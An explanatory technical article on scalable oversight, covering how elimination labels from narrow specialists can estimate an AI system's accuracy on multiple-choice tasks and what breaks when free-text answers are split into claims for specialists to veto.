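# Splitting free-form AI answers into claims that specialists can veto

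## Elimination labels in multiple-choice tasks

Developers usually measure an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, and train it by rewarding answers that a person or an automatic checker approves. Both require somebody who can recognise a right answer. Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with cases where nobody can, because the work is too difficult for its supervisors or draws on more disciplines than any of them knows. One approach is to collect rejections instead of approvals. People who cannot say what the right answer is may still know that a particular answer is wrong, and with enough such rejections it is possible to estimate how often a system is right. Researchers have worked out the statistics for multiple-choice questions, but not for free-form answers, which may run to a page of statements. A natural first step for free-form answers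 is to split the text into separate claims that people can reject one at a time.

The method began with multiple-choice questions that cross several fields. For example, a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, the lungs or the nervous system, and a cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but still be sure that it is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) build their method on this example in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. They argue that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so partial judgments like the cardiologist's may be all that people can offer on the hardest questions. Their slides for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference add two more cases: a financial analyst who can tell that a company does not belong to the analyst's industry, and an engineering team that can tell that a bug is not in its part of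 the system.

Here, a specialist is a person competent to judge in one narrow field, and a veto is a specialist's judgment that something is wrong. In a multiple-choice task, the specialist vetoes an option, which produces an elimination label (called a complementary label in the technical literature). This label marks one option as wrong without identifying the right one, whereas an ordinary label gives the right answer. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the idea, points out that the two kinds of label are equivalent when a question has only two options, since ruling out one establishes the other. With four options, an elimination label leaves three candidates, and with sixteen it leaves fifteen.

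### From a yes-or-no question to an accuracy estimate

The protocol of Yin and colleagues assumes that every question has K options, exactly one of them right, and that each option falls in the field of one specialist. For each question, the organisers pick one of the K options uniformly at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the organisers give the question an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, they give it an elimination label for that option. The AI system separately answers all the questions, and the organisers compare its answers with the labels. No specialist has to solve a question or look at an option outside their own field.

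Because exactly one of the K options is right, a randomly drawn option has the same 1/K chance of getting a yes on every question, easy or hard. The questions with ordinary labels are therefore a fair sample of all the questions, and so are those with elimination labels. The random draw also means that, when the answer is no, the eliminated option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

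From that last fact the estimator follows in a few lines. Let A be the system's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let q be the share of elimination-labelled questions on which the system avoided the eliminated option. A correct answer always avoids it, since the eliminated option is wrong. An incorrect answer sits on one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist's veto falls on that same option with probability 1/(K − 1). So

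q = A + (1 − A) × (1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

The formula is easier to read in terms of errors, as 1 − A = (K − 1)(1 − q). The total error rate is K − 1 times the rate at which the system chooses the eliminated option, because the vetoes miss errors on the other wrong options. Suppose there are four options and q is 0.933. The system then chose the eliminated option on 6.7% of the questions. Those are a third of its mistakes, so it is wrong on about 20% of questions and its accuracy is 0.80. The original formula gives the same figure, 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80.

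Without the correction, q greatly overstates a system's accuracy. On four-option questions, a system that is always wrong still avoids the eliminated option two times in three, and one that guesses at random avoids it three times in four. On sixteen-option questions, the always-wrong system reaches 14/15, or 0.933, the same q as a system with 80% accuracy on four-option questions.

Yin and colleagues show that the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true accuracy. A single estimate can still be far off, and can even be negative if the vetoes fall on the system's errors more often than expected by chance.

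The estimate is also unbiased only if people don't influence which option is drawn. Yin and colleagues warn against asking people to pick the most plausible wrong option. Suppose the system with 80% accuracy on four options always chooses the most tempting wrong option when it makes a mistake. If people always eliminate that option, the system chooses it on 20% of questions, the formula triples this to an error rate of 60%, and the estimated accuracy drops to 40%. If people eliminate the most absurd option instead, the system never chooses it, and its estimated accuracy is 100%. A specialist who volunteers whichever rejection comes easily would be doing something close to eliminating the most absurd option.

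### What an elimination label is worth

Multiplying the observed errors by K − 1 multiplies the random fluctuation in them as well, and this is why elimination labels are less informative than ordinary ones. With n labels, the observed share q has variance q(1 − q)/n. The estimate of A has (K − 1)² times that variance, which simplifies to

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n.

For a system with accuracy A on questions with K options, an estimate of A has variance A(1 − A)/n from n ordinary labels and (1 − A)(A + K − 2)/n from n elimination labels. Dividing the second variance by the first gives 1 + (K − 2)/A, the number of elimination labels needed to match the precision of one ordinary label. For four options and an accuracy of 0.80, that number is 1 + 2/0.8 = 3.5. The estimate would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points with 100 ordinary labels and 7.5 points with 100 elimination labels. Reducing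 it to 4 points would take 350 elimination labels.

The less accurate the system, the more elimination labels it needs for each ordinary label. On four-option questions, a system with chance accuracy needs 9. With sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%, it needs 71. The method therefore needs the fewest labels when a system is already good and chooses among a few options, which is not quite the situation the cardiologist example suggests.

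For a question with K options, it takes at least K − 1 vetoes to match the value of one ordinary label. Three different vetoes on the same four-option question leave one option, so they are equivalent to one ordinary label. The same three vetoes spread over three questions are worth a little less unless the system is always right, because whether a veto reveals an error then depends on which option it rules out. In a related study, *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on several elimination labels per item. They found that splitting each set into single labels worked well, but treating the set as a whole worked better.

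In practice, the protocol gives an evaluator both types of label. Four hundred four-option questions should yield about 100 ordinary labels and 300 elimination labels. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine them. The first averages the two accuracy estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that the more precise one counts for more. In the running example, the weights are 0.54 for the ordinary labels and 0.46 for the elimination labels. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary labels alone and 4.3 for the elimination labels alone. The second is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of A that makes the two observed counts most probable. Here that value solves a quadratic equation, and in large samples it is close to the weighted average.

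The best weights depend on the accuracy that the evaluator is trying to find, so Yin and colleagues use an estimate. The combined figure stays unbiased if the estimate comes from a separate batch of questions. Their experiments take the estimate from the same batch, which only guarantees that the figure approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows.

They also prove loose bounds that hold for finite samples without approximation. For 300 elimination labels on four-option questions, with q at 0.933, the estimate is within about 23 points of the truth with 95% certainty. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 8 or 9 points.

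### The experiments

Yin and colleagues generated the elimination labels by computer, drawing a wrong option at random for each question in existing datasets with known answers. No specialist took part in any of the experiments. They explain that collecting real tasks beyond any single expert's ability would have been too expensive. The experiments therefore test the arithmetic under ideal conditions, because every generated veto was correct as long as the dataset's answer was, while human vetoes will sometimes be wrong.

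The first tests used four standard benchmarks: the 9,795 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test; MedQA-USMLE, which has medical licensing questions; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and MATH-MC, a multiple-choice version of a mathematics benchmark, run with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The tests evaluated two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano on the mathematics and GPT-5-nano on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run in brackets. The reference column gives the accuracy measured with every ordinary label in the dataset.

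| Benchmark (options) | Reference | 300 ordinary labels | 300 elimination labels | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA-USMLE (4) | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA (4), 120 labels | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH-MC (5) | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
| MATH-MC, step by step (5) | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |

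The elimination-only estimates are close to the reference on average, but they vary widely between runs. On MMLU-Pro, the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the close average of 77.0 is partly luck. Luck also partly explains why elimination labels alone came closer to the reference on GPQA than ordinary and elimination labels combined, since their standard deviation there was more than 9 points. Across the five tests, the combination had the smallest average distance from the reference, 1.4 points, against 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. It also used far more data, with K − 1 elimination labels for each ordinary one. For MMLU-Pro, that meant 2,700 elimination labels on top of the 300 ordinary ones.

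Yin and colleagues also checked the exchange rate directly by drawing as many elimination labels as the variance formula required, which is about eleven per ordinary label on MMLU-Pro. The spread of the estimates was then close to that of ordinary labels on all five tests, as expected from the formula (on MMLU-Pro, for instance, it was 2.5 points against 2.4). The estimates were 2 to 3 points below the reference on four tests and 4 points above it on GPQA, though three runs per test are few for judging such gaps.

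Two further datasets come closer to the division of labour that motivates the method. One is EDINET-Bench, where the task is to identify a Japanese company's industry from its financial report. There are sixteen industries, each of which would have its own analysts. On the original 496 reports, ordinary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Elimination labels gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so they provided almost no information. The reported standard deviations are consistent with about 31 reports having ordinary labels and 465 having elimination labels. At roughly 71 elimination labels to one ordinary label, those 465 provide as much information as six or seven ordinary labels, and adding them reduced the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

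When Yin and colleagues extended the dataset to 3,269 reports, the spread of the elimination-only estimate fell to 5.9 points. That estimate was 26.6%, compared with 21.7% from the ordinary labels and 22.6% from combining the two.

The method did much better on the medical dataset, a collection of paper abstracts sorted by disease category. Ordinary labels gave 70.4%, elimination labels 68.8% and the combination 69.7%, all with standard deviations of about one point or less. The categories stand in for medical specialties because Yin and colleagues knew of no public medical benchmark whose classes match specialties exactly. Some categories are far more common than others in both the medical dataset and the extended financial one. This imbalance does not harm the estimator, because options are drawn uniformly regardless of how often each is correct.

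### Using the estimate to guide a search

An accuracy estimate can also help improve a system. Yin and colleagues tried this with two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which a language model designs workflows, which are arrangements of prompts and model calls that answer a question. The program scores each workflow on a set of validation questions and uses the scores to propose better ones. Normally the score is accuracy against known answers. Yin and colleagues replaced it with a score computed from elimination labels, then measured the best workflow on separate test questions with known answers. They used 120 validation and 800 test questions for MATH-MC and the medical abstracts, and 88 validation and 458 test questions for GPQA.

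On all three datasets, the workflows found this way beat the seven hand-designed baselines, which included step-by-step prompting and a debate between copies of a model. For the medical abstracts, ADAS found a workflow that lists the medical principles in an abstract, then uses that list to classify it. AFlow's best workflow writes a review of the abstract, generates several candidate answers and picks the most consistent one.

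The result is encouraging, but Yin and colleagues ran each search with two scores, the raw share q and the corrected accuracy estimate, and reported whichever did better. The choice mattered for ADAS, which reached 47.2% on GPQA with the raw share and 42.4% with the corrected estimate, but 61.6% and 67.8% respectively on the medical abstracts. AFlow's results hardly changed in either case. Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise, which the correction amplifies and which does more damage when the signal is weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correction multiplies the noise and the real differences between workflows by the same factor, so it never changes which of two workflows scores higher on the same labels. The gap must come from how the search programs use the size of the scores, or from chance.

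Chance could have affected the results considerably, because with 88 validation questions, one elimination label on each and an accuracy near 47%, the corrected score has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The baselines were workflows that people had designed. The results don't include a comparison with the same search guided by ordinary labels, which would show how much worse the search does with the weaker elimination labels.

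### Where the idea came from

The estimator predates its use for overseeing advanced AI. Ishida and colleagues introduced complementary labels in 2017 to save money, because crowdworkers can answer a yes-or-no question about one randomly chosen class faster than they can pick the right class from a long list. Their paper already describes treating a yes as an ordinary label and a no as a complementary one. They proved that a classifier can learn from the noes alone if the loss function (the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce) meets a symmetry condition. As with the sixteen industries, elimination labels alone worked poorly when there were many classes. A simple model trained only on these labels recognised handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy when there were three possible digits, but less than 60% when there were ten. Combining the two kinds of label helped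 here too. On another set of ten handwritten digits, accuracy was 43.7% with ordinary labels alone, 28.5% with elimination labels alone, and 59.3% with both.

Ishida, Niu and colleagues removed the symmetry condition in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018). Their rule converts any loss on ordinary labels into a loss on elimination labels with the same expected value, by adding up the loss over all K options and subtracting K − 1 times the loss on the eliminated one. In right-or-wrong scoring, the loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Any prediction mismatches all the options but one, so the sum is always K − 1. The subtraction reduces this to 0 if the prediction avoids the eliminated option and leaves it at K − 1 if the prediction matches that option. The average of these scores estimates the error rate and is the estimator of Yin and colleagues in another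 form. The 2018 paper also put its rule to a similar use, choosing between trained models when no ordinary labels are available to check them.

Later work has dealt mostly with labels that break the assumptions. In *CLImage* (2023), Wang, Mai and colleagues collected elimination labels from crowdworkers, who ruled out the true class 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and favoured some classes over others. Research on such uneven labels continues, for example in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026). Yin and colleagues changed the reason for using elimination labels. In the earlier work, someone could have supplied the right answer at some expense.

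### Open-ended tasks

Everything described so far depends on a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack such a list. They note that some open-ended tasks can be recast as a choice among options, and the method then applies unchanged. For others, the elimination label may be ill-defined and the formulation may need revision. They add that when human feedback is no longer available and it becomes unclear what counts as a right answer, neither type of label can be reliably defined, and evaluators would need new measures of accuracy.

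They also distinguish their approach from the older proposal of breaking a hard task into pieces that people can check. Their approach keeps the task whole and divides the judging among experts, which they consider an advantage when a task is hard to split. Some of that advantage is lost with free-form answers, because a cardiologist who reads a two-page diagnosis may be competent to reject one sentence of it and have no view on the rest.

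## What changes when the answer is free text

In an invented example, a company's payment service fails, and the company asks an AI system to explain why. The system's report contains five claims. A claim is one statement from an answer, small enough for somebody to judge by itself.

| | Claim | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A database table was locked for 60 seconds. | Database engineer |
| 2 | A lock of over 30 seconds makes the payment program resend requests. | Payments engineer |
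| 3 | The resent requests filled the network link. | Network engineer |
| 4 | So the outage began in the database. | None |
| 5 | A 10-second limit would have prevented it. | None |

Each engineer can check one claim. Claim 4 draws on all three fields, and claim 5 is about something that never happened, so there are no logs of it.

The story is realistic. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 outages at 11 organisations in which a system stayed overloaded after the original problem had passed. Retried requests sustained the overload in more than half of these outages.

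The accuracy estimator of Yin and colleagues doesn't apply directly to the engineers' vetoes. It relies on three things that a multiple-choice question supplies and the outage report doesn't: a known number of options, exactly one right option, and a random choice of which option to query.

### What a multiple-choice question supplies

The estimator multiplies the observed errors by K − 1, where K is the number of options. An evaluator who counts four options when there are seven will multiply by 3 instead of 6 and report half the true error rate, no matter how many labels there are.

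Free text comes with no list of possible answers to count. An evaluator could put the same question to the system many times and count the distinct meanings among its answers, but would tend to miss rare ones. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate that ten samples should be expected to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four, if a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare. They correct the count with a formula from ecology, where researchers use the number of species a survey found only once to estimate how many it missed. If ten answers contain five meanings, three of which occur once, the estimate is 5 × 10/(10 − 3), or about seven. If all ten answers differ, as page-long reports nearly always will in some detail, the formula divides by zero, and McCabe and colleagues switch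 to a measure of how closely the answers resemble one another.

When exactly one option is right, a veto on one makes the others more likely. With four equally likely options, one veto raises the probability of each remaining option from 1/4 to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The claims in a report, however, can all be true or all be false. If the database engineer vetoes claim 1 because the lock lasted only 20 seconds, claim 2, that the payment program resends requests after 30 seconds, is as likely as before. If several claims are independent and each has a 0.8 probability of being true, a veto on one leaves the others at 0.8. Some claims do depend on others, as claim 4 depends on the ones before it, but this is because of their content rather than the format.

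Whole answers don't exclude each other either. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of South Africa, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts free-form answers into eight classes by comparing them with a reference answer. If the task is to name three cities in Europe, a completely different set can be just as correct as the reference. An answer can also be partial (only two cities), add something true (where the cities are) or add something false (a fourth city outside Europe).

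Yotkova and colleagues asked three models 1,000 questions, and human annotators sorted the answers into classes. The table gives the number of answers in each class, out of 999 per model.

| Class | Relation to the reference answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | Different, but also correct | 235 | 102 | 242 |
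| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only part of what was required | 37 | 251 | 73 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Of GPT-4o's 827 answers in the four correct classes, 448 differed in content from the reference or added to it. The questions came from multiple-choice tests, and the models were told to answer concisely, as in an exam, so longer and more open tasks probably leave even more room for correct answers that differ. Only one annotator labelled each answer, so the exact counts are less certain than they look. Still, a free-text question can have many correct answers, so approving one does not rule out the others, as it would in a multiple-choice test.

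Choosing at random which option to query keeps people's preferences out of the labels, but readers of free text usually decide for themselves what to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts tested a system that answers scholarly questions. When its answers included full citations, only one expert in ten set out to check them, and others found wrong citations by accident. An organiser can restore the random choice by numbering the claims and drawing one at random, but only from the claims that have a specialist, which are claims 1 to 3 in the outage report.

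### A claim as a question with two options

A claim can itself be treated as a multiple-choice question, with "true" and "false" as the options. For K = 2 the estimator becomes

A = (2 − 1)q − (2 − 2) = q,

so there is nothing to correct. The number of elimination labels worth one ordinary label, 1 + (K − 2)/A, also falls to 1. When the network engineer correctly vetoes claim 3, the claim has its full label, "false".

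The formula assumes that the organisers draw one of the two options at random, so this does not show that claims are an easier case than multiple choice. Half the time the organisers would draw "false" and ask the network engineer whether claim 3 is false. A "no" would confirm that the claim is true, and the method was meant to work without such confirmation. Specialists who only veto can only eliminate "true". The AI system has asserted all five claims, so its choice is always "true" and every veto eliminates that choice. Among vetoed claims q is therefore always 0, however good or bad the system is.

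Accuracy can be estimated only from how many claims escape a veto. A standing claim is one that a competent specialist examined and did not veto, but that does not confirm it. The payments engineer may let claim 2 stand because it is right, or because nobody on the team remembers the exact time limit. In multiple-choice tasks, a veto is a weak signal because it leaves several options open. With claims, a veto is a strong signal, but the absence of one is weak. The share of standing claims equals the share of true claims only if specialists veto every false claim and no true one, or if the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

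Evaluators can extend the method to free text in three ways. They can recast the question as a list of options, build a list from the system's own answers, or use no list and have specialists judge claims.

### Recasting the question as a list

A list of options would suit the debugging case of Yin and colleagues, in which each engineering team can rule out its own part of a failing service. "Why did payments fail?" becomes "Which component is at fault?", with the database, the payment program and the network link as options. Some automated tools already answer this way. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) describes a system built on a language model that combines logs, request traces and performance measurements, then names the faulty component and explains the cause. The system doesn't involve specialists, but they could veto its choice of component.

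If each outage has exactly one faulty component, drawn from a fixed list, the estimator applies unchanged, but most of the report goes unevaluated. Only claim 4 bears directly on which component is at fault, so an evaluator would learn nothing about the quality of the explanation or the proposed 10-second limit.

The list also fails if two components are jointly at fault, which is common in outages like the invented one. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such outages to components that each work well alone but destabilise one another. In the paper's simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, while another program resends any request that has gone four steps without a reply. The system recovers from a mild surge in demand, but after a severe one the resent requests keep the server overloaded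 even though demand has returned to 30. Engineers could fix this by changing either component, making the program wait longer between attempts or making the server handle original requests before repeats.

Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that the root cause of these failures is not a specific bug or hardware fault, and they found more than one trigger in 45% of cases. The researchers who first described this class of failure say the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure. Brooker (2021), in a blog post about their paper, calls this uncontroversial.

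After such an outage, all three engineers could truthfully say that the fault is not in their component. The estimate would then be wrong, and nothing in the result would show it. With three options and no right one, the specialist always says no, which eliminates the system's choice one time in three. So q is 2/3 and the estimated accuracy is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, although every answer was wrong.

If the database and payments engineers both accept blame, the error goes the other way. Only the network can be eliminated, so a system that blames the network in 20% of such outages gets an estimated error rate of 40%. Adding combinations to the list doesn't help much, because three components make seven possible sets of culprits and ten make 1,023, and no single engineer covers an option like "the database and the payment program together".

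### Building a list from sampled answers

Evaluators can also ask the system the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and treat each group as an option. They don't need to list the options beforehand, but the right answer may not be in any group.

Azizi sampled 50 short answers per question from each of three small models and measured how often at least one was right. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, this happened for only 21% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. On the easier TriviaQA, it happened for 68% to 81%. No method of choosing among the groups can exceed these rates. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, also reached only 37% on SimpleQA. Today's best models would do better on such questions, but elimination labels are meant for questions too hard for any one expert, and a system's samples may not include the right answer to those.

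Some failures come from the rule for deciding which answers match. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between never producing the right answer and filtering it out later. When one small model generated 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, between 0.4% and 7.6% of questions had no acceptable answer, depending on how similar an answer had to be to the reference to count as correct.

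*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dilemma in research on statistical guarantees for language models. Earlier methods either restrict a task to a structured format such as multiple choice, or sample answers repeatedly and assume, unrealistically, that one of them is right.

Specialists could at least show an evaluator that some questions lack a right answer, though not which ones. If every question has four groups and one of them is always right, specialists say "yes" to a randomly drawn group 25% of the time. If the right answer is present for only 37% of questions, that falls to about 9%. On questions without a right group, the estimator would still credit the system with an accuracy of 1/K.

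The closest published method to this approach, test-time reinforcement learning, uses no specialists. A model trains on questions without known answers by treating its own most frequent answer as correct. The danger is that this answer may be wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a model whose most frequent answer really is wrong from an unlucky sample in which a wrong answer comes out ahead. Drawing more samples corrects only the second kind of error.

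Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, add elimination labels to this kind of training. They sample 32 or 64 answers and group them by final result. The most frequent answer counts as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. An answer counts as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the samples and the model's uncertainty when producing it was at least average.

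With 32 samples per question, a small model trained this way solved 8.4% of the problems from AIME25, a mathematics competition, compared with 2.6% after ordinary majority training. Its average over five benchmarks rose only from 33.1% to 34.7%, and the stricter rule for accepting a majority may account for part of that gain. A specialist could rule out a wrong answer that the model gives often, but these elimination labels cannot, because they come from the model's own statistics.

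Grouping suits short answers, the only kind Azizi tested. If each of the five claims in the outage report had three plausible versions, there would be 243 possible reports, and fifty samples would miss most of them. Many groups would also differ in several fields at once, so no single specialist could judge the differences.

### Splitting one answer into claims

The remaining method splits a single answer into claims and sends each claim to a specialist who can veto it. It needs neither a list of options nor a right answer somewhere in the samples. Two components can both be at fault, because claims 1, 2 and 3 can all be true. The engineers also examine most of what the report says, instead of only its conclusion. However, the evaluator can no longer rely on the rule that exactly one option is right, and without that rule can't turn a few vetoes into an accuracy estimate.

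Researchers already ask people to judge claims taken from AI-written text. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of AI weather reporting, three meteorologists each labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. Some claims came from AI-written reports and some from reference reports, and the meteorologists did not know which were which. They disagreed significantly, and the labels from one of the language models tested as a judge matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's. The meteorologists were comparing each claim with another report on the same weather, which is not quite the same as judging whether it is true. Even so, splitting a report into claims evidently does not make every claim easy to judge.

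*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,913 claims from AI answers. Three annotators read the question, the full answer and possible evidence before labelling each claim. They could mark a claim as unevaluable, for instance if it was an opinion, or as unclear if they could not understand it. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking the outage report would cost nearly $40. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on the factuality of 94% of them. That is much higher agreement than the meteorologists reached, but the two new annotators could see the passage behind the original judgment, which makes disagreement less likely.

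Neither study divides the claims among specialists in different fields or uses the judgments in an elimination-label estimator. No published trial appears to have combined specialists' vetoes on claims with such an estimator. An evaluator who wanted to try this on the outage report would first have to decide what its claims are. The table at the start of the section makes that look easy because the report is an invented example with five tidy sentences.

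## Splitting an answer into claims without changing what it says

The AI system could have explained the whole outage in one sentence: "Because a database table was locked for 60 seconds and a lock of over 30 seconds makes the payment program resend requests, the resent requests filled the network link, so the outage began in the database and a 10-second limit would have prevented it." No single engineer is competent to judge all of that. Splitting the sentence gives the same five claims as before, but whoever splits it, usually another language model, also rewrites it, and the engineers judge only the rewritten version.

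Decomposition splits an answer into claims. Its fidelity is how closely the claims, taken together, match the meaning of the answer, with nothing added, lost or altered. If fidelity is poor, a specialist may veto a claim that wasn't in the answer, and a real error may never reach a specialist.

### How decomposition works

Most current methods descend from FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the factual accuracy of long AI-written texts. FActScore gives a language model eight worked examples of sentences broken into short facts, and the model breaks up new sentences in the same way. A checker compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that the source supports. The test texts were biographies, whose sentences tend to list separate facts about where somebody was born, studied and worked, so splitting them loses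 little of their meaning. An explanation of an outage is harder to split because its statements depend on one another.

Later methods do more work before they split. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a method called Claimify, which takes an answer sentence by sentence through three stages, each run by a language model:

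- **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute, and cuts the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and removes "mind blowing".
- **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the context. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
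- **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains and adds the context that each claim needs. It puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets would help specialists because an error found only in the bracketed words is the splitter's mistake and shouldn't count against the system. For instance, claim 5 of the outage report might become "A 10-second limit [on database locks] would have prevented [the outage]". The second bracket is safe, but the first is a guess, since the report could also mean a limit on how long the payment program keeps resending. If nothing in the report showed which limit it meant, Claimify would drop the sentence. That is sensible for a fact-checker with thousands of claims to choose from, but the company would lose the only recommendation in the report.

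The selection stage raises a similar problem. Claimify is meant to find material for fact-checking, so it removes speculation and advice. For example, it discarded a sentence saying that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize" transplantation. Metropolitansky and Larson also told human annotators that a general conclusion drawn from the preceding sentences usually contains no checkable claim. These standards might eliminate both claim 4 and claim 5, which give the cause and the remedy the company wanted to know. A decomposition made for specialists should keep such statements and list them as unjudged if nobody can judge them.

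### How small a claim should be

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim for each state, and then further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore leave claim size out of their criteria for a good decomposition.

The technical literature calls this property atomicity. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems et al., 2025) defines it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of nontrivial facts in a claim. A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four facts has 2. Partly trivial fragments, such as "String exists" from splitting "The String is a collection of poetry", have an atomicity below 0.

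Lu and colleagues gave claims of different sizes to several automatic verifiers, each a language model paired with a way of using evidence. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, supplied with retrieved passages, was most confident when judging single facts. A smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident when each claim contained about four facts. Confidence is only a proxy for accuracy, although the two were strongly correlated in these tests (0.88). The models are old and small, so these particular claim sizes matter little now. But the best size evidently depends on the verifier, and that may well be true of people too. A database engineer might find it easier to judge one claim that gives a lock's start, duration and cause than three separate claims.

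A claim should be small enough for one specialist to examine all of it, so that if it stands, somebody competent has considered every part. Splitting can stop there, so no engineer needs to be asked whether a table exists. It is not enough that one specialist can reject the claim alone, because a statement with several parts is false if any part is false. A database engineer who knows that the lock lasted only 20 seconds can reject the entire one-sentence report, so by that test the report never needed splitting. But if the database engineer finds nothing wrong, the sentence stands although nobody has looked at the network.

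A claim that passes this test can still be too large for some purposes. "A backup job locked the table for 60 seconds" is within a database engineer's field, but a veto would not show whether the job or the duration was wrong. An evaluator who wants to locate or count errors has to split the claim again wherever a specialist might reject one part and accept another.

Claim 4, that the outage began in the database, can't pass the test whether or not it is split. Splitting it into database, payments and network parts would only repeat claims 1 to 3 and lose the conclusion, so the evaluator has to leave it whole.

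### The parts of fidelity

Metropolitansky and Larson use three criteria. Entailment means that if the answer is true, each claim taken from it must also be true. Coverage means that the claims capture all the checkable information in the answer. When specialists can veto claims, coverage has to extend to everything the answer asserts, as claims 4 and 5 illustrate. Decontextualisation means that each claim makes sense on its own and keeps the meaning it had in the answer.

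These criteria partly cover qualifiers (such as "over 30 seconds" or "probably") and links (such as "because" or "therefore"), but even a decomposition that scores well can easily lose them. The table shows how each kind of error could mislead the engineers.

| Error | What the specialist receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (entailment) | "A backup job locked a database table for 60 seconds." | The database engineer vetoes it because no backup was running. |
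| Omission (coverage) | Nothing, because claim 2 is missing. | The payments engineer never checks the 30-second rule. |
| Missing context | "The requests filled the link." | The network engineer takes these to be ordinary customer requests and vetoes it. |
| Dropped qualifier | "A lock makes the payment program resend requests." | The payments engineer vetoes it because short locks have no such effect. |
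| Dropped link | "The payment program resent requests." "The network link was full." | Both claims stand, even if other traffic filled the link. |

Additions, missing context and dropped qualifiers make the system look worse than it is, because the engineers correctly veto statements that the system didn't make. Omissions and dropped links make it look better. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and the engineers can't correct for either if they see only the claims. Showing them the original passage as well would let them report a bad split instead of vetoing the claim, but they would have more to read.

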